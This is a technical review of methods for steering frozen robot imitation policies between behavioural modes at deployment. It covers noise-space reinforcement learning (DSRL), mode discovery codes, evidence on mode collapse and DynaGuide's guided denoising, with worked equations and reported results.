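# Steering a trained robot policy between its behavioural modes at deployment: methods, limits and failure risks

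## What a behavioural mode is, and where a trained policy can be steered

A robot policy is a trained network that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Most current policies for robot arms learn by imitation, or behavioural cloning. People operate the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands, and the network learns to reproduce the commands from the images and positions. Demonstrators seldom all do a task the same way, so the recordings may contain several workable ways, and the policy may learn more than one. A behavioural mode is one of these distinct, self-consistent ways of acting, visible in whole trajectories. Steering a policy means biasing or switching which mode it carries out at deployment, without changing its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusted. The policy being steered is called the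 base policy.

The mode can matter as much as finishing the task. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Uncloning*, give the example of a robot that hands a person a knife. A policy trained on mixed demonstrations learns to pass it both handle-first and blade-first, and both complete the handover. One solution is to remove the blade-first recordings and retrain, but that requires the original data and a full training run for each new preference. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) notes that changing the existing policy's weights may make it lose other skills and requires its operators to validate it again.

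### Why imitation yields several modes

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons one observation can have several valid actions. Demonstrators have different styles, two choices may be equally good, or the demonstrator may have reacted to something the robot's sensors did not record.

A network that predicts a single action copes badly with this. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead, and half of the demonstrators steer one unit to the left (−1) while the other half steer one unit to the right (+1). Training by squared error looks for the action $a$ with the smallest average error:

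$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2 = a^2+1$$

The minimum is at $a=0$, an action that nobody demonstrated and that leads straight into the obstacle. Datres and colleagues describe the same problem in robot arms. Several very different sets of joint angles can put the hand at the same point, but the average of two such sets may put it somewhere else.

Generative policies get round the average by learning a distribution over actions and drawing one sample from it at a time.

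### How noise becomes motion

The best-known generative policy dates from 2023, when Chi, Xu and colleagues, in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted the method behind image generators to robot control. A diffusion policy starts from an array of random numbers with the same shape as a short sequence of future actions, and a network cleans this array up in several denoising steps. Each step computes

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\,\bigl(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\bigr)$$

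where $O$ is the recent observation, $A^k$ is the half-cleaned sequence with $k$ steps to go, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise still in it, and the last term is a little fresh noise. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ set the size of the step. What remains at $k=0$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once and then executes. The robot usually carries out only the first part of the chunk, looks again, and begins from new noise. Chi and colleagues found that eight actions between one look and the next worked best on most of their tasks. On the real robot they trained with 100 denoising steps and ran with 10, which took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

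Training also uses squared error here, since the network is given a recorded chunk with noise added and has to predict the noise. It averages left and right only while the noise is heavy, when the chunk could have come from either side and the best guess lies between them. As the noise falls, the partly denoised chunk gets closer to one side, the best guess shifts toward that side, and the remaining steps bring the chunk the rest of the way. The random draw at the start strongly influences which side the chunk ends up on.

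Flow-matching policies work similarly, with a simpler path. During training, the network receives a blend $\tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$ of a recorded chunk $A$ and noise $\varepsilon$, and learns the velocity $A-\varepsilon$ that leads from the noise to the chunk. At deployment, the policy follows the predicted velocity in a few steps. No randomness is added during these steps, so the observation and the starting noise together determine the chunk. *MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that the noise space of an ideal flow policy divides into zones, one for each mode, and that each zone has the same probability as its mode. If 70% of the actions go left, then 70% of the noise draws fall in the "left" zone, and starting from any point in that zone produces an action that goes left. In real policies, limited data, limited network capacity and a small number of steps all shift the end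 points, so noise near the edge of a zone can lead to the wrong mode.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model; it takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) describes a common design. The vision-language backbone condenses the instruction, the camera images and the robot's joint readings into a conditioning vector. A denoiser then turns noise into an action chunk, as above, and that vector is the only information it receives about the scene. Other VLAs have no denoiser and output discrete action tokens one after another. In every design, the values that the network's units or layers take while processing an input are its activations. Activation steering overwrites or shifts these values while the policy runs.

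### What counts as a mode

The word "mode" can refer to differences in goal, route or style. A policy for clearing a table may have learned to fetch either the cup or the plate, which are different goals. It may reach the same cup from the left or from the right, which are different routes to one goal. It may also move fast or slowly, or carry the cup high or low, which are differences of style. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, count both goals and routes as modes. Some behaviour can be described as either. In a simulated kitchen where the robot may handle several objects in any order, handling each object is a separate goal, but over the whole run the order is a route to one overall goal.

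Style, such as speed, fits the term "mode" least well. The formal definition that Datres and colleagues use requires the valid actions at an observation to fall into sets with some distance between them. Passing an obstacle on the left or the right meets this condition, because the obstacle blocks the middle. Speed usually does not, because a medium speed normally works too. Steering speed is therefore more like adjusting a continuous quantity than choosing between separate options, and a test of it has to measure how much the speed changed.

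A mode of a single action also differs from a mode of a whole trajectory. Action modes are peaks in the distribution over the next chunk, while a trajectory mode is a pattern that persists over many chunks. Longhini and colleagues point out that an arm with spare joints can have many action modes but only one trajectory mode, because different joint movements produce nearly the same hand movement. Conversely, a policy with one action mode can have many trajectory modes. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) ran several policies 1,000 times each in the simulated kitchen. Policies that output exactly one action per observation completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as generative policies did, because small differences in what the robot observed could send it to a different object next. When variety comes from the observations in this way, choosing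 the noise gives little control over it.

Steering through noise is also limited because the policy draws new noise for every chunk, while a route takes many chunks to complete. Chi and colleagues explain that if a policy samples each action separately, successive actions can come from different routes, making the robot jitter between them. Sampling actions in chunks reduces the jitter, but a steering method still has to keep to its chosen route until the robot is past the fork. These forks are brief. Ma and colleagues trained an estimator of how strongly the modes differ at each state, and its output peaked where the modes diverge and fell once the robot had taken one branch.

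Interest in trajectory modes predates diffusion policies. Between 2016 and 2018, Gregor and colleagues and then Eysenbach and colleagues developed skill discovery, which gives a policy a "skill" code and trains it to behave so distinctly under each code that one can infer the code from the states it visits (it maximises the mutual information between code and states). That work mostly started from untrained policies, whereas Longhini and colleagues apply the idea to the noise of a policy already trained on demonstrations.

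### Two measures of success

A rollout is one complete run of a policy on a task, in simulation or on a robot. The task completion rate is the share of rollouts that finish the task in any mode, and the in-mode success rate is the share that finish it in a desired mode. If a policy always finishes the task but goes left in half of its rollouts, its completion rate is 100% and its in-mode success rate for "left" is 50%.

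Wang and colleagues report both completion rate and in-mode success for a policy on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline and can go round it on either side. Before any editing, the policy completed every rollout, and its in-mode success averaged 50.0% over the two targets, left and right. Each completed rollout counts for exactly one target, so the average over all $K$ modes must equal the completion rate divided by $K$, however evenly or unevenly the policy splits between them. Their other tasks fit this formula, with 74% completion and 37% in-mode success for two routes, and 86% and 21.5% for four.

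The figure for the best single mode is more informative. It was 54% on Push-T, a nearly even split. It was also 54% on the four-route task, so one route took over 60% of the finished runs there. A method that steers the robot onto that route achieves much less than one that steers it onto a rare route, even if both reach the same in-mode success rate.

### Whether the modes survive training

Steering can bend a policy towards a demonstration but cannot teach it a behaviour it doesn't already know (*Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos*, 2026). It therefore matters in practice whether a policy trained on varied demonstrations has kept their variety, and results on Push-T conflict on this point.

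Chi and colleagues found that their diffusion policy approached the block about equally often from the left and from the right. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead found mode collapse, the loss of all but one or a few of the modes in the demonstrations. They started the block half a turn away from its target, so that pushing clockwise and anticlockwise were equally good, and paired every training demonstration with its mirror image. They trained ten policies from different random seeds, and all ten collapsed. On average, 97.6% of a policy's rollouts went in its more common direction, and eight of the ten policies went the same way in all 50 rollouts. The more common direction varied with the seed, which rules out a bias in the task itself.

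Denoising itself is not the cause either. Zhang and colleagues computed an exact denoiser from the demonstrations, and with the same number of steps it produced both directions in roughly equal shares. They then measured how much each denoiser's output changed as they moved its noisy input from one mode towards the other, at the noise level where the two modes begin to separate. The output varied over a range of 4.29 for the exact denoiser and 0.24 for the trained networks, which had barely learned to favour one mode over the other according to the input.

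Pan and colleagues also found that Push-T samples all went to one side at a position where left and right were equivalent. They then replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. This should badly hurt a policy with two real modes, because the mean would point between them, but the score on Push-T fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. They attribute the lack of modes to sparse data: with so many possible observations, demonstrations rarely show conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. Datres and colleagues also detected little multimodality in standard simulation benchmarks. They add that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot give much probability to many well-separated modes.

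Wang and colleagues measured an even split between left and right, but their rollouts began from 50 different starting states. The policy may always go left from some states and always right from others, so the split does not show that noise determines the direction. Only repeated runs from one fixed start can show that. Anyone planning to steer a particular policy would benefit from running this check first.

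### Where one can intervene

Published methods act at five main places between the operator's wish and the robot's movement:

- The instruction: the operator, or a second model acting for the operator, gives a VLA a more specific command.
- The input noise: a chosen value, or the output of a small trained network, replaces the random draw with which denoising starts.
- The denoising steps: an extra signal, for instance from a model that predicts how the scene will change, nudges the half-cleaned chunk towards a wanted outcome.
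- The choice among candidates: the policy proposes several chunks, and a separate scoring model picks the one to execute.
- The activations: a program shifts or overwrites values inside the network as it processes each observation.

In a variant for VLAs that emit tokens, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) inserts tokens derived from the user's input into the action stream, and the policy generates the rest.

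Changing the instruction often gives only loose control over a policy's mode. The labels in robot datasets tend to name the task but not the manner of doing it, and Longhini and colleagues note that language conveys amounts, timing and end points only coarsely. Ma and colleagues find that when the demonstrated action can be predicted well from the scene alone, training can produce a policy that follows the scene and largely ignores the instruction. Steering can also use the input noise or the denoising steps, but only diffusion and flow-matching policies have these. Choosing among candidates helps only if the candidates differ. Every network has activations, but finding the ones that govern a mode is itself a research problem.

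### What "without retraining" can hide

The phrase covers at least three arrangements. The strictest involves no further training, as with the token insertion just described, which also needs no added module.

More often, researchers freeze the base policy and train an auxiliary module to steer it. Diffusion Steering via Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), which *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) builds on, trains a lightweight second policy by trial and error to pick the input noise. *Dream to Remember* (2026) does the same in a learned simulator instead of on the robot. Its module outputs a mean and a spread for the noise, and setting them back to 0 and 1 restores the original policy exactly. Such a module is far smaller than the base policy, but it still needs data or practice for each new purpose. Wang and colleagues also object that the robot no longer runs a single policy, because the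 steering module has to be deployed with the base policy.

In other cases the weights do change, but the update is short. *Steertuning* combines steering with a two-minute update of a small set of added weights, and Wang and colleagues propose an edit that takes fewer than 500 training steps. By the definition above, even a short weight edit is an alternative to steering.

A policy can also be trained to be steerable before deployment. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) expanded 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands and trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) on them. The resulting VLAs follow commands ranging from whole tasks down to single motions and pixel coordinates, and don't have to be changed at deployment.

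## Finding modes in the input noise of a frozen diffusion policy

If a diffusion policy adds no fresh noise during denoising, its action chunk $a=\pi(s,w)$ depends only on the observation $s$ and the starting noise array $w$, as a flow policy's does. Choosing $w$ therefore gives some control over $a$.

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSRL, a method built on this fact. A small second network, the noise policy, takes the observation and outputs $w$, while the base policy stays frozen.

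### Learning which noise to choose

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using a reward. DSRL treats the frozen base policy as part of the environment. The noise policy's "action" is $w$, the base policy turns $w$ into a chunk, and the robot carries the chunk out. With $P$ for the probabilities of the next state and $r$ for the reward, the new problem is

$$P^{W}(s'\mid s,w)=P(s'\mid s,\pi(s,w)),\qquad r^{W}(s,w)=r(s,\pi(s,w))$$

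This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so almost any existing algorithm applies. Training only has to run the base policy forwards, so it doesn't need the weights or have to pass error signals back through all the denoising steps, which is slow and numerically unstable. In principle, DSRL could steer a proprietary policy available only through an online interface.

Many noise arrays lead to nearly the same chunk, especially where the demonstrators all acted alike. One version of DSRL exploits this with two critics, networks that estimate how much reward will follow. The first critic rates actions and learns from the robot's experience. The second rates noise. To train it, the base policy turns random noise arrays into chunks, which the first critic rates. The noise policy can therefore learn about noise that the robot has never tried. On one simulated assembly task, the version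 without this two-critic design needed about twice as much practice. *OGPO* (2026) strengthens DSRL by proposing several noise arrays, keeping the one that the critic rates highest, and training the noise policy to imitate its own successful runs.

DSRL has produced strong results on real robots. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a base policy on ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl, and it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 practice rollouts with DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. A standard algorithm that started from the same demonstrations but learned the robot's actions directly succeeded in none. The team also used DSRL to steer π0, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters and 1,600 numbers in each action chunk. Its success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 to 18 out of 20 after 80 practice rollouts, and at putting a spoon on a plate from 15 to 19 out of 20 after 65.

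All of these figures are task completion rates. The reward on the real robots was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and the experiments included no count of modes. To make DSRL produce a particular mode, an operator would have to reward only that mode, then train another noise policy for each additional mode.

DSRL can also only choose among actions the base policy can produce. Earlier work applied the same idea to normalising flows, which are invertible networks, so every possible action can be reached from some noise array. Diffusion policies lack this guarantee. Wagenmaker and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee every diffusion policy is steerable, that training on very narrow data may leave too few options, and that they cannot measure the possible improvement in advance. The base policy's success rate is not enough to predict it either. They compared two base policies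 of different sizes that performed almost identically before steering, and DSRL improved the larger one faster. They guess that the larger policy had captured more varied behaviour.

### One code for a whole rollout

DSRL picks new noise for every chunk, and only the reward links one choice to the next. Behavioral Mode Discovery, the method of Longhini and colleagues, adds an integer code $z$ from 0 to $K-1$. The method draws $z$ at random at the start of each rollout and keeps it fixed until the end. The noise policy receives $z$ along with the current state, so it can learn a different pattern of noise choices for each code. The base policy never receives $z$, unlike a policy trained with a mode input.

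The codes have no preset meanings. A classifier $q(z\mid s)$ estimates which code was active from a state the robot has visited, and the noise policy earns reward when the classifier gives the true code a high probability. The codes are easy to distinguish if code 0 always sends the robot left and code 1 always sends it right, but the classifier can only guess if both send it left by the same path.

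The quantity behind this reward is the mutual information between codes and states, which measures how much a visited state reveals about the code:

$$I(Z;S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid s)}{p(z)}\right]$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing code $z$, and $p(z\mid s)$ is the true probability that $z$ was in force, given that the robot visited $s$. That second probability is unknown, so the classifier has to stand in for it. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z\mid s)$ inside the logarithm splits the expression in two:

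$$I(Z;S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the classifier is exactly right. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

$$I(Z;S)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]$$

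A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate too low, never too high, apart from sampling error.

Why score states rather than actions? Noise affects where the robot goes only through what the robot does, so noise, action and next state form a chain, $W\to A\to S'$. The data processing inequality says that no later link in such a chain can carry more information about the start than an earlier one:

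$$I(W;S')\le I(W;A)$$

The classifier scores states instead of actions so that the noise policy can't earn reward for commands that differ between codes but have no effect on the robot's movement. Any information about the noise in the next state must have been present in the action, but many differences between actions don't affect the next state.

However, it does not guarantee that the codes will produce different routes. In two of the simulated tasks, the state includes the robot's joint positions, so the classifier could still tell two codes apart by the bend of the elbow even if the hand followed the same path. Longhini and colleagues also write the classifier as $q(z\mid s,a)$ in parts of their training description, and a classifier that also takes the action as input would reopen the loophole.

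Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a code $z$, with all codes equally likely, and hold it for the whole rollout.
2. For each chunk, let the noise policy choose $w$ from the current state and $z$. The frozen base policy turns $w$ into actions, the robot executes them, and a new state $s'$ results.
3. Pay the noise policy a reward of $\lambda\,(\log q(z\mid s')-\log p(z))$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of this reward against the task's own.
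4. After a batch of rollouts, update the noise policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and train the classifier to recognise the codes from the states just visited.

With four codes and $\lambda=1$, the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.25)=1.28$ when the classifier gives the true code a probability of 0.9. The reward falls to 0 at a probability of 0.25, which is guessing at random, and to −1.61 at 0.05.

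Training leaves out the task reward for the first 200 epochs, because the noise policy could otherwise settle on one high-reward mode before the codes had separated. The rollouts start short and grow longer, because it is easier to tell the codes apart over a few steps than to keep each one consistent over a whole task.

### The estimate for one, two and four modes

Longhini and colleagues first tested the estimate on a problem where they knew the answer. A point moves across a plane from the origin towards a goal. They made three sets of demonstrations, with one, two and four goals, trained a diffusion policy on each set, and ran mode discovery with four codes each time.

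Four equally likely codes make $-\log p(z)$ equal to $\ln 4=1.386$ nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The average of $-\log q(z\mid s)$ is the classifier's loss, the quantity that its training tries to reduce. The estimate should therefore equal $\ln 4$ minus the loss, and the published figures fit this closely:

| Modes in the demonstrations | Estimate (nats) | Ideal value | Classifier loss | Estimate plus loss |
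|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.58 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.06 | ln 4 = 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.39 |

The rising estimate and the falling loss are thus one measurement expressed in two ways, and the second does not independently confirm the first.

With one mode, the classifier does no better than giving each code a probability of one quarter. With two modes and four codes, it can at best narrow the code down to a pair, because at least two codes must share a mode. This would give an estimate of $\ln 2$, and the measured estimate reaches 84% of that. With four modes, the estimate reaches 76% of the ideal. A loss of 0.33 means that the classifier typically gave the true code a probability of about 0.72.

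Even a noise policy that sent each code to its own goal every time would score below $\ln 4$, because every rollout starts from the same point, where all codes look alike, and the average includes these early states. In the plots of individual codes, each code produces its own coherent set of paths.

The estimate can't exceed $\ln K$, so four codes can never reveal a fifth mode. A more serious problem is that the estimate can be positive even without a gap between modes. Suppose a policy has one broad mode, in which the noise shifts the path smoothly from slightly left to slightly right. Four codes could divide that range into four strips, and the classifier could learn to tell them apart. Longhini and colleagues prove that multimodality makes the mutual information between noise and actions positive, but it is also positive whenever the noise has any effect on the action, so a positive value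 doesn't establish multimodality. The zero for the one-goal policy is reassuring, but they occasionally saw different codes lead to the same mode, which they attribute to the measure's sensitivity to small differences between states.

### How many modes survive a task reward

Longhini and colleagues mainly aim to improve a policy by reinforcement learning without the reward causing mode collapse, and control through $z$ is a by-product. A reward for finishing does nothing to preserve a second way of finishing, and it often favours one way over another. They suspect that path length caused the collapse in Avoid, a task with 24 routes between obstacles. Their training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a reward that arrives 50 steps later counts for about 40% less.

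They ran 1,024 evaluation rollouts for each policy and repeated the training three times. A mode counts as covered if at least 80% of the rollouts in that mode succeed. Coverage differs from the in-mode success rate because a policy can cover a mode it seldom chooses. The table gives the task completion rate, followed by the average number of modes covered.

| Task | Modes | Base policy | DSRL alone | DSRL with mode discovery |
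|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: touch a ball behind an obstacle | 2 | 32%, 0 | 98%, 2 | 100%, 2 |
| Lift: stand a peg upright | 2 | 14%, 0 | 78%, 0.67 | 88%, 1.67 |
| Avoid: pass between obstacles | 24 | 94%, 20 | 100%, 2 | 100%, 10 |
| ANYmal: walk to any of four goals | 4 | 41%, 0 | 100%, 1 | 97%, 3.67 |
| Franka Kitchen: three subtasks in any order | 24 | 0%, 0 | 99%, 1 | 82%, 2.33 |

ANYmal is a four-legged robot, tested here in simulation. Its base policy headed for all four goals about equally often but reached them too rarely to cover any modes by this measure. DSRL made the robot reliable but sent it to only one goal. Adding mode discovery kept nearly full coverage of the four goals and lowered the completion rate by three percentage points.

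Results on the other two large tasks are less encouraging. In Avoid, the base policy covered 20 routes. Mode discovery kept only half of them, though that was five times as many as DSRL alone. In the kitchen task, it raised the number of subtask orders covered from 1 to 2.33, out of a possible 24, while completion fell from 99% to 82%.

On ANYmal, Longhini and colleagues also tried replacing the codes with an exploration bonus, for either randomness or novelty, but both variants still ended up with one goal. A small network that adds corrections to the finished actions, without codes, did as well as mode discovery on this task and also kept 3.67 goals at 98% completion. However, it collapsed to a single mode in both Avoid and the kitchen.

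Mode discovery fails when the task needs actions that the base policy doesn't have. Longhini and colleagues took the policy trained on four goals in the plane and rotated the rewarded goals by 22.5 degrees. DSRL alone covered one goal. With mode discovery it averaged 1.33, and completion dropped from 100% to 33%. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both versions averaged a third of a goal. Combining mode discovery with the network that corrects finished actions covered all four goals after both rotations, so the codes could still work once that network supplied the movements that the noise could not reach.

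### Using the codes as controls

After training, an operator can fix $z$ and observe the robot's behaviour. The clearest evidence that this selects a mode comes from ANYmal. Longhini and colleagues ran three separately trained noise policies for 1,024 episodes each, from randomly varied starting states. Each code led to its goal with high consistency. In two of the policies, the four codes covered all four goals. In the third, two codes led to the same goal and another goal was lost, which explains the average of 3.67. Success per goal ranged from 89% to 100%, counting only the goals each policy still used. The code determined the goal even though the starting states varied, which is better evidence of control through noise than an even split over many starts would be.

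The codes have no human meaning, though. The first two noise policies found the same four goals, but no code led to the same goal in both. So after each training run, someone has to try every code and write down what it does. That takes a few minutes with four codes and longer with the 64 used in the kitchen.

The designer also has to set the number of codes beforehand, without knowing how many modes there are. Using as many codes as there are modes can still miss a mode. On the plane with goals rotated by 45 degrees, using the network that corrects finished actions, four codes recovered three of the four goals, while eight or sixteen recovered all four. But when the base policy's weights were fine-tuned instead, average coverage fell from 3 goals with four codes to 2.33 with eight and 2 with sixteen.

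A mode that works in training may also stop working later. Longhini and colleagues jammed a joint in one of ANYmal's legs and retrained the noise policy under that fault. Overall completion was 69%, but the rates for the four goals an operator could select were 2%, 79%, 92% and 98%.

### Whether trained policies hold distinct modes

All of this assumes that the base policy contains distinct modes and that the noise can reach them. Pan and colleagues challenge this most directly. They studied why generative policies do well at imitation and concluded that learning several modes contributes little to that success.

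One study compared generative policies with regression policies, which output one action per observation, using the same network architectures on 28 benchmarks. The generative policies had a clear advantage on only a handful of tasks, which demanded precision, such as inserting a part. Tasks known for having several solutions showed no substantial gap between the two kinds of policy. The study also examined states where several actions ought to be equally good, including the start of the kitchen task, when the robot could begin with any of several objects. Different noise draws produced one cluster of actions instead of several. Averaging 64 sampled actions in the kitchen task reduced success only from 99% to 97%.

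In another experiment, Pan and colleagues tried to remove all variety from the demonstrations by recording new ones from a trained policy with its noise fixed at zero. The generative policy still beat regression on the new data, so variety can't be the whole explanation for its lead, though the lead shrank from 20 percentage points (78% against 58%) to 8 (72% against 64%). They call this a slight narrowing and allow that some hidden multimodality may remain. "Slight" seems too weak for a loss of more than half the lead, although demonstrations recorded from a policy may also be easier for a regression policy to imitate for other reasons.

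They also propose a two-step policy that makes a first guess at the action and then refines it. It uses noise only during training and is deterministic at deployment. On the longest of four sets of language-instructed tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, against 81.6% for a flow policy. If policies of this kind replace diffusion and flow policies, noise-steering methods such as DSRL and mode discovery will have no input noise to control.

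One reply is that Pan and colleagues were explaining performance, not whether modes exist. A policy can score 97% on Push-T whether it uses one direction or two. Their illustration also shows that a generative policy learns both modes when the data contain two clearly different actions for the same state. If the modes are missing because the demonstrations are sparse, as they believe, richer data might restore them.

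Balancing the demonstrations may not prevent collapse, since Zhang and colleagues' Push-T policies collapsed even on balanced data. Ordinary noise had almost no influence on what these policies did. When the researchers fed the same 256 noise arrays to their exact denoiser and to the trained policies, the exact denoiser's outputs matched 174 different demonstrated chunks. The trained policies' outputs matched 2.6 on average, and three of the ten policies produced only one.

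The same thing happened outside Push-T. In two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, more than 95% of rollouts began with the same arm. In two others with four modes each, one mode never appeared. A real humanoid robot used the same hand in every test of a given task, although its demonstrations were split evenly between the hands.

Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to how training pairs noise with actions. Standard training pairs each demonstrated action chunk with an unrelated noise array. Action chunks contain far fewer numbers than images, so the chunks for going left and going right overlap heavily once noise is added. If the network doesn't learn to separate them well enough as the noise is removed, a small chance bias from training sends nearly every rollout to one side.

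Their remedy changes only how chunks are paired with noise arrays. In each training batch, an algorithm matches them to minimise the total distance between chunks and their noise. Similar chunks then tend to get noise from the same region, so the region carries information about the mode without labels. On Push-T, the share of the rarer direction rose from 2.4% to 35%. The two modes that had vanished from the four-mode tasks reappeared in 16% and 11% of rollouts.

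The recovered modes are often unreliable. One of the two succeeded in 86% of its rollouts, but the other, in a task of rotating a printed code, succeeded in only 40%. The humanoid divided its work evenly between its hands, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other, with a single training run for each. Starting the matching later also left the Push-T modes less balanced, with 77% of rollouts going in the more common direction when it started at epoch 100, compared with 65% at epoch 50. Because the matching happens during training, it can't help a finished policy whose weights have to stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each mode appeared under random noise, but did not test whether someone could select a mode by choosing the noise.

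The strongest evidence against the sceptics is the ANYmal result, where changing the code changed the goal. But it is limited evidence about policies in general, because Longhini and colleagues combined demonstrations from four separately trained walkers, one per goal, so the modes were far apart by design. DSRL's gains on real robots show that the noise strongly affects the outcome, but they are weaker evidence still, because small corrections within one mode could have produced them.

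The two sides come closest to testing the same thing in the kitchen. Pan and colleagues found a single cluster of actions at the start, while the noise policy of Longhini and colleagues completed some sequences that began with the kettle and others that began with the microwave. The base policies were different, so one may have had modes that the other lacked. Both findings could also be right. A single draw of noise may only nudge the arm, but a noise policy selects new noise for every chunk and can push the arm the same way each time. If the base policy switches objects abruptly when its observations change, a few nudges might be enough to cause the switch. The robot would then have several trajectory modes that noise can select, even though every chunk comes from one cluster.

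Random sampling can't detect modes of that sort or rule out a mode that only unusual noise would reach. A fairer test of the collapsed policies would run mode discovery on them, with several codes, from the fixed starting position where their random rollouts all went the same way. If the classifier still couldn't tell the codes apart after ample training, that would be good evidence that changing the noise could do little to steer these policies.

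## Pushing the denoising steps towards a chosen outcome

An operator can also steer a diffusion policy by adjusting the partly denoised action chunk at every denoising step, so that it drifts towards the result they want. Unlike choosing the starting noise, this changes the denoising process itself. The idea comes from image generation, where it is called classifier guidance. A second network estimates how well an unfinished image fits a label, and each step shifts the image in the direction that improves the fit. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) applies this to robots, using a second network that predicts what the scene will look like if the robot carries out the chunk.

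### From a picture of the goal to a push on the action

The operator gives DynaGuide one or more images of wanted outcomes, such as an open drawer, and optionally some of outcomes to avoid. DINOv2, a pretrained image network, converts each image into features, with 384 numbers for each of 256 patches. A separately trained dynamics model takes the features of the current camera image and an action chunk, and predicts the features of a later image. This was the image at the end of the task in the simulated experiments, and at the end of the chunk on the real robot. The dynamics model has about 16 million parameters, compared with 18 million for the policy it steers in simulation.

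Let $\phi$ stand for DINOv2 and $\hat z$ for the dynamics model's prediction from the observation $O$ and the half-cleaned chunk $A^k$. With wanted images $g_i^+$ and unwanted images $g_j^-$, the score of the chunk is

$$d=\log\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{-\lVert\phi(g_i^+)-\hat z\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)-\log\sum_j \exp\!\left(\frac{-\lVert\phi(g_j^-)-\hat z\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The score rises as the predicted outcome gets closer to a wanted image and further from the unwanted ones. Without unwanted images, the score depends only on the distance to the wanted image. In practice, Du and Song used the plain distance instead of its square because it gave more stable results.

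Since the whole calculation is differentiable, the computer can work out how a small change to each number in the chunk would change $d$. This gradient then corrects the policy's estimate of the noise:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(O,A^k,k)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla_{A^k}\,d$$

Here $1-\bar\alpha_k$ is the share of the chunk's variance that is still noise, and $s$ is the guidance strength. Each denoising step removes the estimated noise from the chunk, so subtracting the gradient from the estimate moves the chunk towards a higher score.

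The square root has a reason. A trained denoiser's estimate is approximately $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$ times the gradient of $\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the policy's own probability distribution over chunks at that noise level. Substituting this gives

$$\hat\varepsilon\approx-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla_{A^k}\bigl(\log p_k(A^k\mid O)+s\,d\bigr)$$

Each denoising step therefore moves towards actions that are likely under the base policy and score highly, where $s$ is the weight on the score. At $s=0$, the base policy is unchanged, and increasing $s$ gives the goal images more influence relative to the demonstrations.

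Du and Song's formula combines several goals by taking the logarithm of the sum of their probabilities, so the nearest goal has the most influence. With $\sigma=30$ and plain distances of 10 and 50 to two goals, the nearer goal receives 79% of the weight in the gradient. A smaller $\sigma$ increases its share. Adding the scores of the individual images would instead multiply their probabilities, which would steer the policy towards all the outcomes at once. That makes no sense if one image shows a pressed button and another an open drawer, and Du and Song found that it failed.

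The dynamics model also has to work on action chunks that are still noisy. Du and Song added noise to half of the actions in its training data, and steering became much less effective when they left this out. A model trained only on clean actions gives unreliable gradients early in denoising.

### DynaGuide's own tests

The simulated tests used CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm stands at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured cubes. The base policy had learned to manipulate any of these. A trial ended when the robot had moved or operated one object, or after 400 steps, and counted as a success only if the robot had done what the operator wanted. The figures below are therefore in-mode success rates, where each mode is a different goal.

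When the targets were the fixed parts of the desk, DynaGuide produced the wanted behaviour in 70% of trials on average. This was 8.7 times the base policy's rate, which was therefore about 8%. A policy trained from the start to take a goal image as input was nearly perfect, so someone who can retrain and has good goal images gains nothing from DynaGuide on this task.

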